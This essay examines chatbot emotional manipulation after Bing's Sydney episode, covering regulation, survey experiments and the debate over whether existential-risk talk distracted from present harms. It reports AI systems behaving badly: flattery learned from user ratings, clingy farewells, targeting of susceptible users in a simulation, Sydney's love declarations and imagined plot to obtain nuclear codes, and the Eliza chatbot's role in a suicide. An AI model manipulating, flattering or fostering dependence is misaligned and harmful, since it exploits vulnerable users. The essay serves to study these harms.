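Sharma and colleagues found that Claude's users gave more approval than average to conversations that risked distorting their beliefs. OpenAI partly attributed the overly supportive behavior of its April 2025 model to a new training signal based on users' thumbs up and thumbs down. In the month-long British study, users' first impressions overstated how much they would go on liking a warm chatbot, so a company that trains on ratings of single conversations will tend to make its product warmer than its users want in the long run. Kirk and colleagues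 also scored 100 models released from 2023 to 2025 and found that they became steadily more relationship-seeking.

Later evidence therefore supports the part of the mechanism in which people's approval can make a model warmer and more flattering. The evidence that a model can single out its most susceptible users, which is more disturbing, comes only from the simulation. It is also not known how the clingy farewells arose. Companies may have trained their models for engagement or instructed them to reply this way, or the models may have imitated clingy characters in fiction.

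### People whom averages can hide

The simulated therapist also illustrates what a trial on the general public can miss. Suppose that a warm chatbot lowered the well-being of one person in 100 by a full standard deviation and did not affect anyone else. Average well-being would fall by 0.01 standard deviations. The British trial could not have detected a change that small, because its estimate for emotional health was uncertain by about 0.05 in either direction. Two of its five versions were warm, so if the groups were about equal in size, roughly 800 people got a warm one, and about eight of them would have been much worse off after the month.

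Larger samples would help only up to a point. Akbulut and colleagues note that it would be unethical to cause participants real harm, so experimenters use invented funds and small bonuses. It would also be unethical to assign a suicidal teenager to a possessive chatbot. The experiments can support Véliz and Eisikovits's view that nearly everyone is somewhat susceptible, but they can't confirm or refute Olson's fear that a few vulnerable users will come to serious harm.

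People who claim that chatbot manipulation harms a few hidden victims ought to say what evidence would count against the claim, since reassuring averages can't rule it out. A companion app whose characters now beg users to stay could test it fairly easily by giving a random half of its users a plain goodbye instead, then comparing how often people in each half mention suicide, stop sleeping or ask for help. The test would expose nobody to anything worse than the existing product, and with millions of users it should detect even a rare harm.

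## Whether talk of catastrophe drew attention from manipulation

Critics called Bing's chatbot manipulative within days of its launch, but most experiments on manipulative chatbots date from 2025 and 2026, and New York and California began regulating companion chatbots only in 2025. Some people blame delays like this on the fear that AI will end the world. They think catastrophe is so gripping that it draws attention away from harms that are already happening.

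Applied to Sydney, this displacement claim has three parts: catastrophe dominated the coverage, this made people less concerned about manipulation, and users got protection later as a result. Each part needs its own evidence, because newspapers could have covered catastrophe heavily without making anyone less concerned about lonely chatbot users, and lawmakers could have neglected those users for unrelated reasons.

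### What critics thought people were overlooking

People began making the displacement claim almost as soon as Sydney became famous. On 5 March 2023, John Naughton complained in his Guardian column *Misplaced fears of an ‘evil’ ChatGPT obscure the real harm being done* (2023) that Roose's transcript had added to a moral panic about language models, which people variously saw as untrustworthy, out of control or a threat to humanity's existence. Naughton wrote that "nobody talks about" the environmental harm done by the computing. On his blog, Naughton (2023) summed up the column as a call to worry about "corporate grabs and environmental damage". He did not mention emotional manipulation in either place.

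His column even gave readers a reason to ignore manipulation. He called people's habit of humanising chatbots "daft" and wanted to wean them off it. Véliz and Sacasas thought chatbots would hurt people through this same habit. Readers who see the habit as a silly mistake are unlikely to ask how a company might use it.

Other critics of catastrophe talk pointed to different neglected harms. Malik (2023), in *moral outsourcing from humans to machines*, wrote that an "obsession with fantasy fears" helped hide more mundane problems. In his example, police arrested a man called Reid after facial-recognition software misidentified him. Alex Hanna and Emily Bender worried in Scientific American about synthetic text that people mistake for reliable information and that amplifies bigotry. According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, Britain's House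 of Lords warned that exaggerated fears for human existence must not distract policymakers. The near-term dangers listed there are cyber attacks, child abuse material, terrorist content and disinformation. In a later column, excerpted in beSpacific's *Why AI is a disaster for the climate*, Naughton added bias, inscrutability, unaccountability and "hallucination" to his list.

These writers could be right that talk of catastrophe draws attention from present harms in general, including manipulation. But their lists suggest that manipulation also competed for attention with other present harms, and often got less. Misinformation was probably its strongest competitor. Véliz had complained in March that manipulation was getting too little attention compared with misinformation. TU Delft's *The ethical concerns associated with Large Language Models* reprints a letter in which the philosopher Michael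 Klenk made the same complaint to The Economist in May about its article on the risks of language models. He thought the potential for manipulation at scale was a much deeper problem than the spread of false information.

Even people who took harm to vulnerable users seriously could rank it below other dangers. In his essay on the death of Pierre, the Belgian who had confided in the chatbot Eliza, Marcus ranked this kind of harm below misinformation, cybercrime and, in the medium term, disruption to employment. He didn't list human extinction, so it can't have been why he ranked such harm lower.

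### What the coverage of Sydney was about

Much of the coverage was a reaction to Roose, who wrote that he no longer thought factual errors were the biggest problem with AI models. He now worried that the technology would learn to influence people, "sometimes persuading them to act in destructive and harmful ways". He then mentioned the fear that it might "perhaps eventually" carry out dangerous acts of its own. His concern had therefore shifted from false information to manipulation first and catastrophe second.

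The New York Times presented the story as both manipulation and catastrophe. The line under the article's headline mentions the declaration of love, while the transcript's headline quotes the chatbot as saying "I Want to Be Alive". Roose ended with a foreboding that AI had crossed a threshold and the world would never be the same, which is closer to the catastrophe reading. He also described a message that Microsoft's safety filter deleted soon after it appeared. In it, the chatbot imagined engineering a deadly virus, or persuading an engineer to hand over nuclear access codes. The second scenario is a catastrophe that begins with manipulation, so it would be hard to place in only one category.

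The Verge used "emotionally manipulative liar" in a headline, while TIME quoted Leahy's warning about later systems. Willison's notes on the 2024 Ars Technica event list some of the February coverage. Most of the headlines there are about a chatbot that had lost its mind, threatened people or flown into a rage. They are not about human extinction or the emotional welfare of users. Many readers probably took Sydney as a funny and slightly alarming story about a search engine, and comedy may have drawn more attention away from manipulation than talk of catastrophe did.

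This is a handful of articles, and Willison's list comes from someone who thought the chatbot was manipulative. For AI news in general, Hoes and Gilardi, two political scientists at the University of Zurich, cite Roe and Perkins's analysis of British headlines as evidence that alarmist coverage often matches existential themes. But that finding can't show how reporters interpreted Sydney's behavior. To find out, someone would have to collect the stories about Bing from February and March 2023 and record the main worry in each, with separate categories for false information and for plain weirdness. It would also matter where the stories ran, since one front-page article can reach more people than dozens of blog posts.

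Talk of catastrophe did not dominate the well-known articles. It became much more prominent later that spring, when the argument was no longer mainly about Bing.

### The pause letter

On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on existential risks, published an open letter asking AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. According to *Why They're Worried* (Struckman and Kupiec, 2023), it collected more than 50,000 signatures in under two months. In May leading AI scientists and chief executives signed a one-sentence statement that compared the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. These warnings annoyed critics, and *Big bang, low bar* quotes a Nature editorial that called "fearmongering narratives about existential risks" unconstructive and asked for serious discussion of actual risks. It also describes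 how the subject was being discussed in the White House and Downing Street by the autumn, before Britain's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November.

Manipulation got far less attention. After La Libre reported Pierre's death, fifty academics signed an open letter calling for action against manipulative AI. *Manipulation and the AI Act*, by Joshua Krook of the University of Antwerp, quotes this letter and one from KU Leuven, a Belgian university, both from around the end of March. The Leuven signatories, including De Ketelaere, wrote that "everyone is vulnerable", because people react emotionally to realistic conversation even when they don't want to. They answered the objection that humans write harmful things too by saying that an AI system can do it on a much larger scale. They added that a human who had behaved as Eliza did would have been guilty of incitement to suicide and of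 failing to help a person in need.

The two campaigns were very different, so the gap between 50 signatures and 50,000 doesn't by itself show that talk of catastrophe drew attention from manipulation. According to Struckman and Kupiec, the Future of Life Institute had personally approached hundreds of prominent researchers and industry figures weeks before it published anything. It also had Elon Musk's name. The Belgian academics were responding to a death that had been in the news for a few days. Their letters would have had trouble competing with a well-organised campaign on any subject.

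Struckman and Kupiec, two students at MIT, emailed 143 early signatories of the pause letter and got 37 contributions, including interviews with 21 people. Most of those who replied did not expect the apocalyptic outcomes the letter mentions, and hardly any expected a pause. They signed to get the attention of developers, regulators or the public. One of them, the computer scientist Moshe Vardi, signed even though he "disagreed with almost every line".

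Several signatories worried about manipulation or about people becoming attached to chatbots. Camilo Rojas, a researcher at the MIT Media Lab, thought it was unnecessary and even dangerous to make AI seem human. He was troubled by products that presented ChatGPT as a "coach", because people form strong bonds with coaches. Ricardo Baeza-Yates brought up the death in Belgium. Alessandro Perilli, a technology executive, said that the power of AI had changed since ELIZA but people hadn't. In Friends of Europe's *The world needs a time out on AI development*, other signatories wrote that they feared malign actors using AI to manipulate societies, not AI developing a will of its own. Their concern was manipulation on a political scale, which is different from the kind Sydney attempted.

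Struckman and Kupiec say that their sample is small and consists of people who were willing to talk. Still, some of those people belonged to both camps, which is a problem for the idea that the two were competing for attention. The Future of Life Institute itself had written about manipulation before most people had heard of chatbots like Bing's. In a paper on the EU's planned AI Act, the Future of Life Institute (2022) cited reporting on Instagram's effects on teenage girls and on Cambridge Analytica, the political consultancy that exploited Facebook users' data.

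The interviews can also be read in a less comforting way. People worried about emotional attachment signed a letter about something else. The public saw the letter and its famous signatories, and Struckman and Kupiec found that almost nobody paid attention to the rest. If Rojas and Baeza-Yates had spent that week campaigning for the Belgian letter instead, a few more people might have read it. This would be a kind of displacement, though the signatories chose it because they thought a big letter would do more good than a small one.

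### What regulators heard in the spring of 2023

Warnings about manipulation did reach officials while the argument over the pause was at its height. Marcus reported that Mathieu Michel, Belgium's secretary of state for digitalisation, called Pierre's death "a serious precedent". At about the same time, BEUC, the umbrella group for Europe's consumer organisations, called for an inquiry in *Investigation by EU authorities needed into ChatGPT technology*. Its deputy head, Ursula Pachl, said there were growing concerns that ChatGPT and similar chatbots "might deceive and manipulate people". BEUC then wrote to European authorities on 12 April.

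On 1 May Michael Atleson, a lawyer at the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, published a warning to companies on its website. He wrote that the agency was concerned about firms using generative AI to steer people, deliberately or not, into harmful decisions, and about people's unwarranted trust in such tools. National Technology News' *European consumer groups raise ‘serious concerns’ about generative AI* reported that 13 consumer groups had jointly called for urgent investigations. Russell testified to the Senate in July, largely about the loss of control over AI but also about people's emotional reliance on chatbots.

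Even Pachl listed manipulation as one of several dangers, along with disinformation, discrimination and fraud. But regulators had been told about it, so a lack of warning can't explain their failure to act.

### Whether frightening headlines reduce other concerns

Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the second part of the displacement claim directly in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three survey experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people in total, none of whom took part in more than one. The first, in February, had 3,000 American participants. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans.

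Some participants read five headlines, each with an opening paragraph, about AI as a catastrophic risk. Others read five about its immediate harms or five about its benefits, and a control group read none. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times, so that differences in tone between newspapers would not affect the results. Participants then rated whether AI was capable of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how much they would matter if they happened.

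These are the average changes that Hoes and Gilardi attribute to the catastrophe headlines:

| What people rated | February | May | June |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability of causing existential harm (1–5) | +0.28 | not asked | +0.25 |
| AI's capability of causing immediate harm (1–5) | +0.18 | not asked | +0.12* |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1–10) | not asked | +0.36* | +0.07* |
| Impact of immediate harm (1–10) | not asked | −0.42* | +0.11* |

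(An asterisk marks a change that was not statistically significant at the usual 5% level after correction for the number of tests.)

The catastrophe headlines made people more worried about catastrophe. In most of the comparisons, they also made people slightly more worried about immediate harms or made no clear difference. The exception was in May, when people who had read about catastrophe thought immediate harms would matter less, a result that narrowly missed statistical significance. The simple average of the May and June figures for impact is a fall of about 0.15 points on a ten-point scale, which is small even if it is real.

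People in every group were also more worried about immediate harms than existential ones to begin with. They thought immediate harms were more likely and AI was more capable of causing them. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Gilardi concluded that public discussion "shouldn't be 'either-or.'" These results are good evidence that reading about extinction doesn't make people stop caring about other harms.

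The experiments are weaker evidence about Sydney. Hoes and Gilardi mostly discuss bias, misinformation and job losses as immediate harms, and don't mention emotional manipulation by chatbots. A person could stay worried about losing their job without ever thinking about what Replika says to lonely people. The control group had also lived through the same year of AI news as everyone else, so the experiments measured the effect of five more headlines on people who had probably seen plenty. They can't show what those people would have thought if the pause letter had never existed.

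A rating scale also lets people report high concern about two risks at once, since someone who gives extinction an eight can give bias an eight as well. Hoes and Gilardi asked some participants to rank risks, which forces a choice, but their published test of the distraction hypothesis uses the ratings.

Editors and lawmakers have to choose among issues. A front page has room for one lead story, a committee can hold only so many hearings, and a minister preparing a summit on advanced AI has less time for a bill on companion apps. A legislature could therefore neglect manipulation even if every voter were worried about it. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) also separates the effect on individuals from the effect on institutions. It counts Hoes and Gilardi's result against a simple version of the distraction claim for individuals, but leaves open whether catastrophe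 talk affects funding, expertise and the attention of regulators. It also cites an argument by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential agendas for governing AI can make documented harms less visible.

The Bletchley summit is the best example for their side, because heads of government have very little time and they spent some of it on advanced AI. But the summit process complicates the example, because it also led governments to commission an international assessment of AI risks. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who had signed the pause letter, went on to lead it. According to Spotmedia's *AI chatbots are not our friends*, the assessment now warns that companies design more and more systems to build relationships with users, and that companion services have tens of millions of users. Bengio said that even ordinary chatbots can become companions. Officials first focused on catastrophe,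 and their attention later extended to emotional attachment, though it took a few years.

### Europe's ban on manipulative AI

The first protections came quickly. Italy issued an order against Replika, and Microsoft then limited Bing. But each measure covered only one company's product, and users of other chatbots had to wait for general rules.

The European Commission had already proposed a rule against manipulation in 2021, which would ban AI systems that use subliminal techniques or exploit the vulnerabilities of certain groups. Tegan Cohen's *Regulating Manipulative Artificial Intelligence*, published on 1 March 2023, found the proposal badly matched to the problem. AI systems were getting better at finding the weak points in an individual's decisions, so a rule about vulnerable groups would miss much of what they could do.

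The final AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, has a broader ban. It covers purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques as well as subliminal ones, if they distort people's behaviour in a way that causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. The ban has applied since February 2025. It probably wouldn't cover Sydney's conversation with Roose, because the harm to him was small. It would be much more likely to cover Eliza's conversations with Pierre.

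Krook doubts that the Act would protect someone like Pierre. It can take into account harm that builds up over time, but he thinks it is unlikely to prevent harm from long, manipulative conversations. A chatbot could worsen a person's state of mind over months through exchanges that each seem insignificant. He also doubts that the Act's requirement to tell people they are talking to a machine would help much. People can become attached to a chatbot even when they know it is a machine, and he points to evidence that such labels can make them trust it more.

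Garofalo and Vecchione's research supports his doubt about labels. The slow harm he describes is partly a problem of detection. Each message to Pierre may have looked legal on its own, but a regulator who could read all six weeks of messages would have found the harm much easier to detect. The EU would still have to decide what happens when the ban fails. *Why Europe Needs Conversational Liability for AI Harms*, published by Tech Policy Press, criticizes the Act for assuming that compliance will prevent harm and argues that companies should be legally responsible for the damage when it doesn't.

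The order of events matters more to the displacement claim than the wording does. The Commission proposed its ban on manipulation almost two years before Sydney became publicly known. After ChatGPT came out, lawmakers added rules for powerful general-purpose models, including some on the risk of large-scale accidents, but these started to apply six months after the ban did. Governments quarrelled over the added rules in late 2023 while the rest of the Act was on hold, which may have delayed the ban by a few weeks out of the about four years it took.

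### What prompted the American measures

The United States had no comparable law in progress, and the wait there was longer. In June 2025 a coalition of advocacy groups filed a complaint with the Federal Trade Commission and with attorneys general and licensing boards in every state. The groups objected to characters on Character.AI and Meta's AI Studio that posed as mental health professionals, according to Consumer Federation of America's *Consumer Advocates Demand Investigation into Blatant Deception by AI Companies* (2025). That September the commission opened an inquiry and ordered seven companies to explain how they test their companion chatbots for harm to minors and what they do to limit it. The commission used a power to study an industry, so the inquiry did not accuse anyone of breaking the law. Verfassungsblog (2025) discusses the inquiry together with the case of Adam Raine, whose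 parents had sued OpenAI a few weeks earlier.

New York's law on companion chatbots took effect in November 2025, and California's in January 2026. Both require companies to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts and contain rules about reminding people that they are talking to a machine. California's has extra protections for minors and lets injured users sue. The school-laptop suit against Google relies partly on the California law.

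As passed, these laws deal with disclosure and suicide more than manipulation. A companion chatbot that answers a goodbye with "Please don't leave, I need you!" could comply with both, as long as it periodically told users it was software.

Sydney doesn't seem to have prompted any of this. Setzer's mother campaigned for the California law, and its supporters cited his death and Raine's. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in October 2025, just under a year after Roose reported on Setzer in the New York Times. That is fast for a new kind of law, so most of the American delay falls between February 2023 and October 2024, when the public knew about Sydney and Pierre but not yet about an American child.

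California's experience counts against the idea that the two subjects compete for attention. Its legislature worked on both in the same session, and Newsom signed a law about catastrophic risks from the most advanced AI models two weeks before he signed the one about companions. Different legislators sponsored the two laws, which may have helped, and a smaller legislature with fewer staff might not have managed both.

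### Other reasons for the delay

The lack of documented injuries is probably the simplest explanation. In early 2023, a legislator who wanted to regulate manipulative chatbots could point to a journalist who had slept badly, some distressed Replika users, and one death in Belgium whose causes were unclear. Krook also cites the case of Jaswant Singh Chail, a British man whom a chatbot had encouraged in his plan to kill the Queen, but the court gave its judgment only later in 2023. Phillip Isola of MIT, who signed the pause letter, told Struckman and Kupiec that many people take the pragmatic view that "you need the first catastrophe to regulate it". He was talking about AI in general, but his remark also fits the history of companion chatbots rather well.

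The Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *2026 AI Chatbots Report* (2026) found little scientific support for a general causal link between chatbot design and emotional harm across a population, though a growing number of studies find correlations. It also found that nobody has adequate systems for independent safety testing or incident reporting, so legislators are waiting for evidence that companies don't have to collect. Talk of catastrophe could have made this worse if it drew researchers and grants away from studying companion apps. But the companies behind these apps had their own reasons not to publish what their chatbots said to people who were trying to leave.

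Commercial interest could have caused delay in two ways. Companies may have used catastrophe as a diversion, as a writer in Undark suggested, because drawing attention to a hypothetical threat costs them much less than dealing with present harms. They may also simply have resisted rules that would cost them money, which they could do without talking about catastrophe. Technology companies had lobbied against a stricter bill on children's use of companion chatbots, and Newsom vetoed it on the day he signed California's companion law.

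*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) disputes the diversion theory. In one version of the theory, talk of extinction makes AI seem powerful, and the resulting hype and investment distract people from real harms. The paper's simpler explanation is that ChatGPT's success caused both the investment and the fear. It accepts that executives who oppose regulation while promising to regulate themselves could distract from present harms, but questions whether talk of existential risk gives them that influence. It also observes that companies worry a good deal about immediate harms because these damage their brands. Microsoft's reaction to Sydney is an example. When the most famous warning of 2023 called for a pause, the leading companies ignored it and carried on training, as CyberScoop's Greg Otto noted in an article on a later campaign.

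Lawmaking is also slow whatever the subject. Bengio gave this as a reason for signing the pause letter, writing that "laws take time to be passed", so it was important to raise awareness quickly. Pachl used the same fact to argue for the opposite priority, that the authorities should use existing consumer law to investigate ChatGPT at once if the AI Act was years away.

Her argument makes it harder to blame the delay on slow legislatures. Consumer protection agencies could already act against companies that deceived people, as Atleson had told companies in May 2023, but the Federal Trade Commission didn't open its inquiry into companion chatbots until more than two years later. The agency may have spent some of that time on other AI issues, some of them possibly about catastrophe, but there were also elections, other cases and a change of administration. Showing that concern about catastrophe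 displaced work on manipulation would require agency records of what staff worked on and which proposals they turned down. Grant-makers' files and legislative committees' agendas would also help. A memo showing that staff postponed work on companion chatbots to focus on extinction risk would be much better evidence than headlines.
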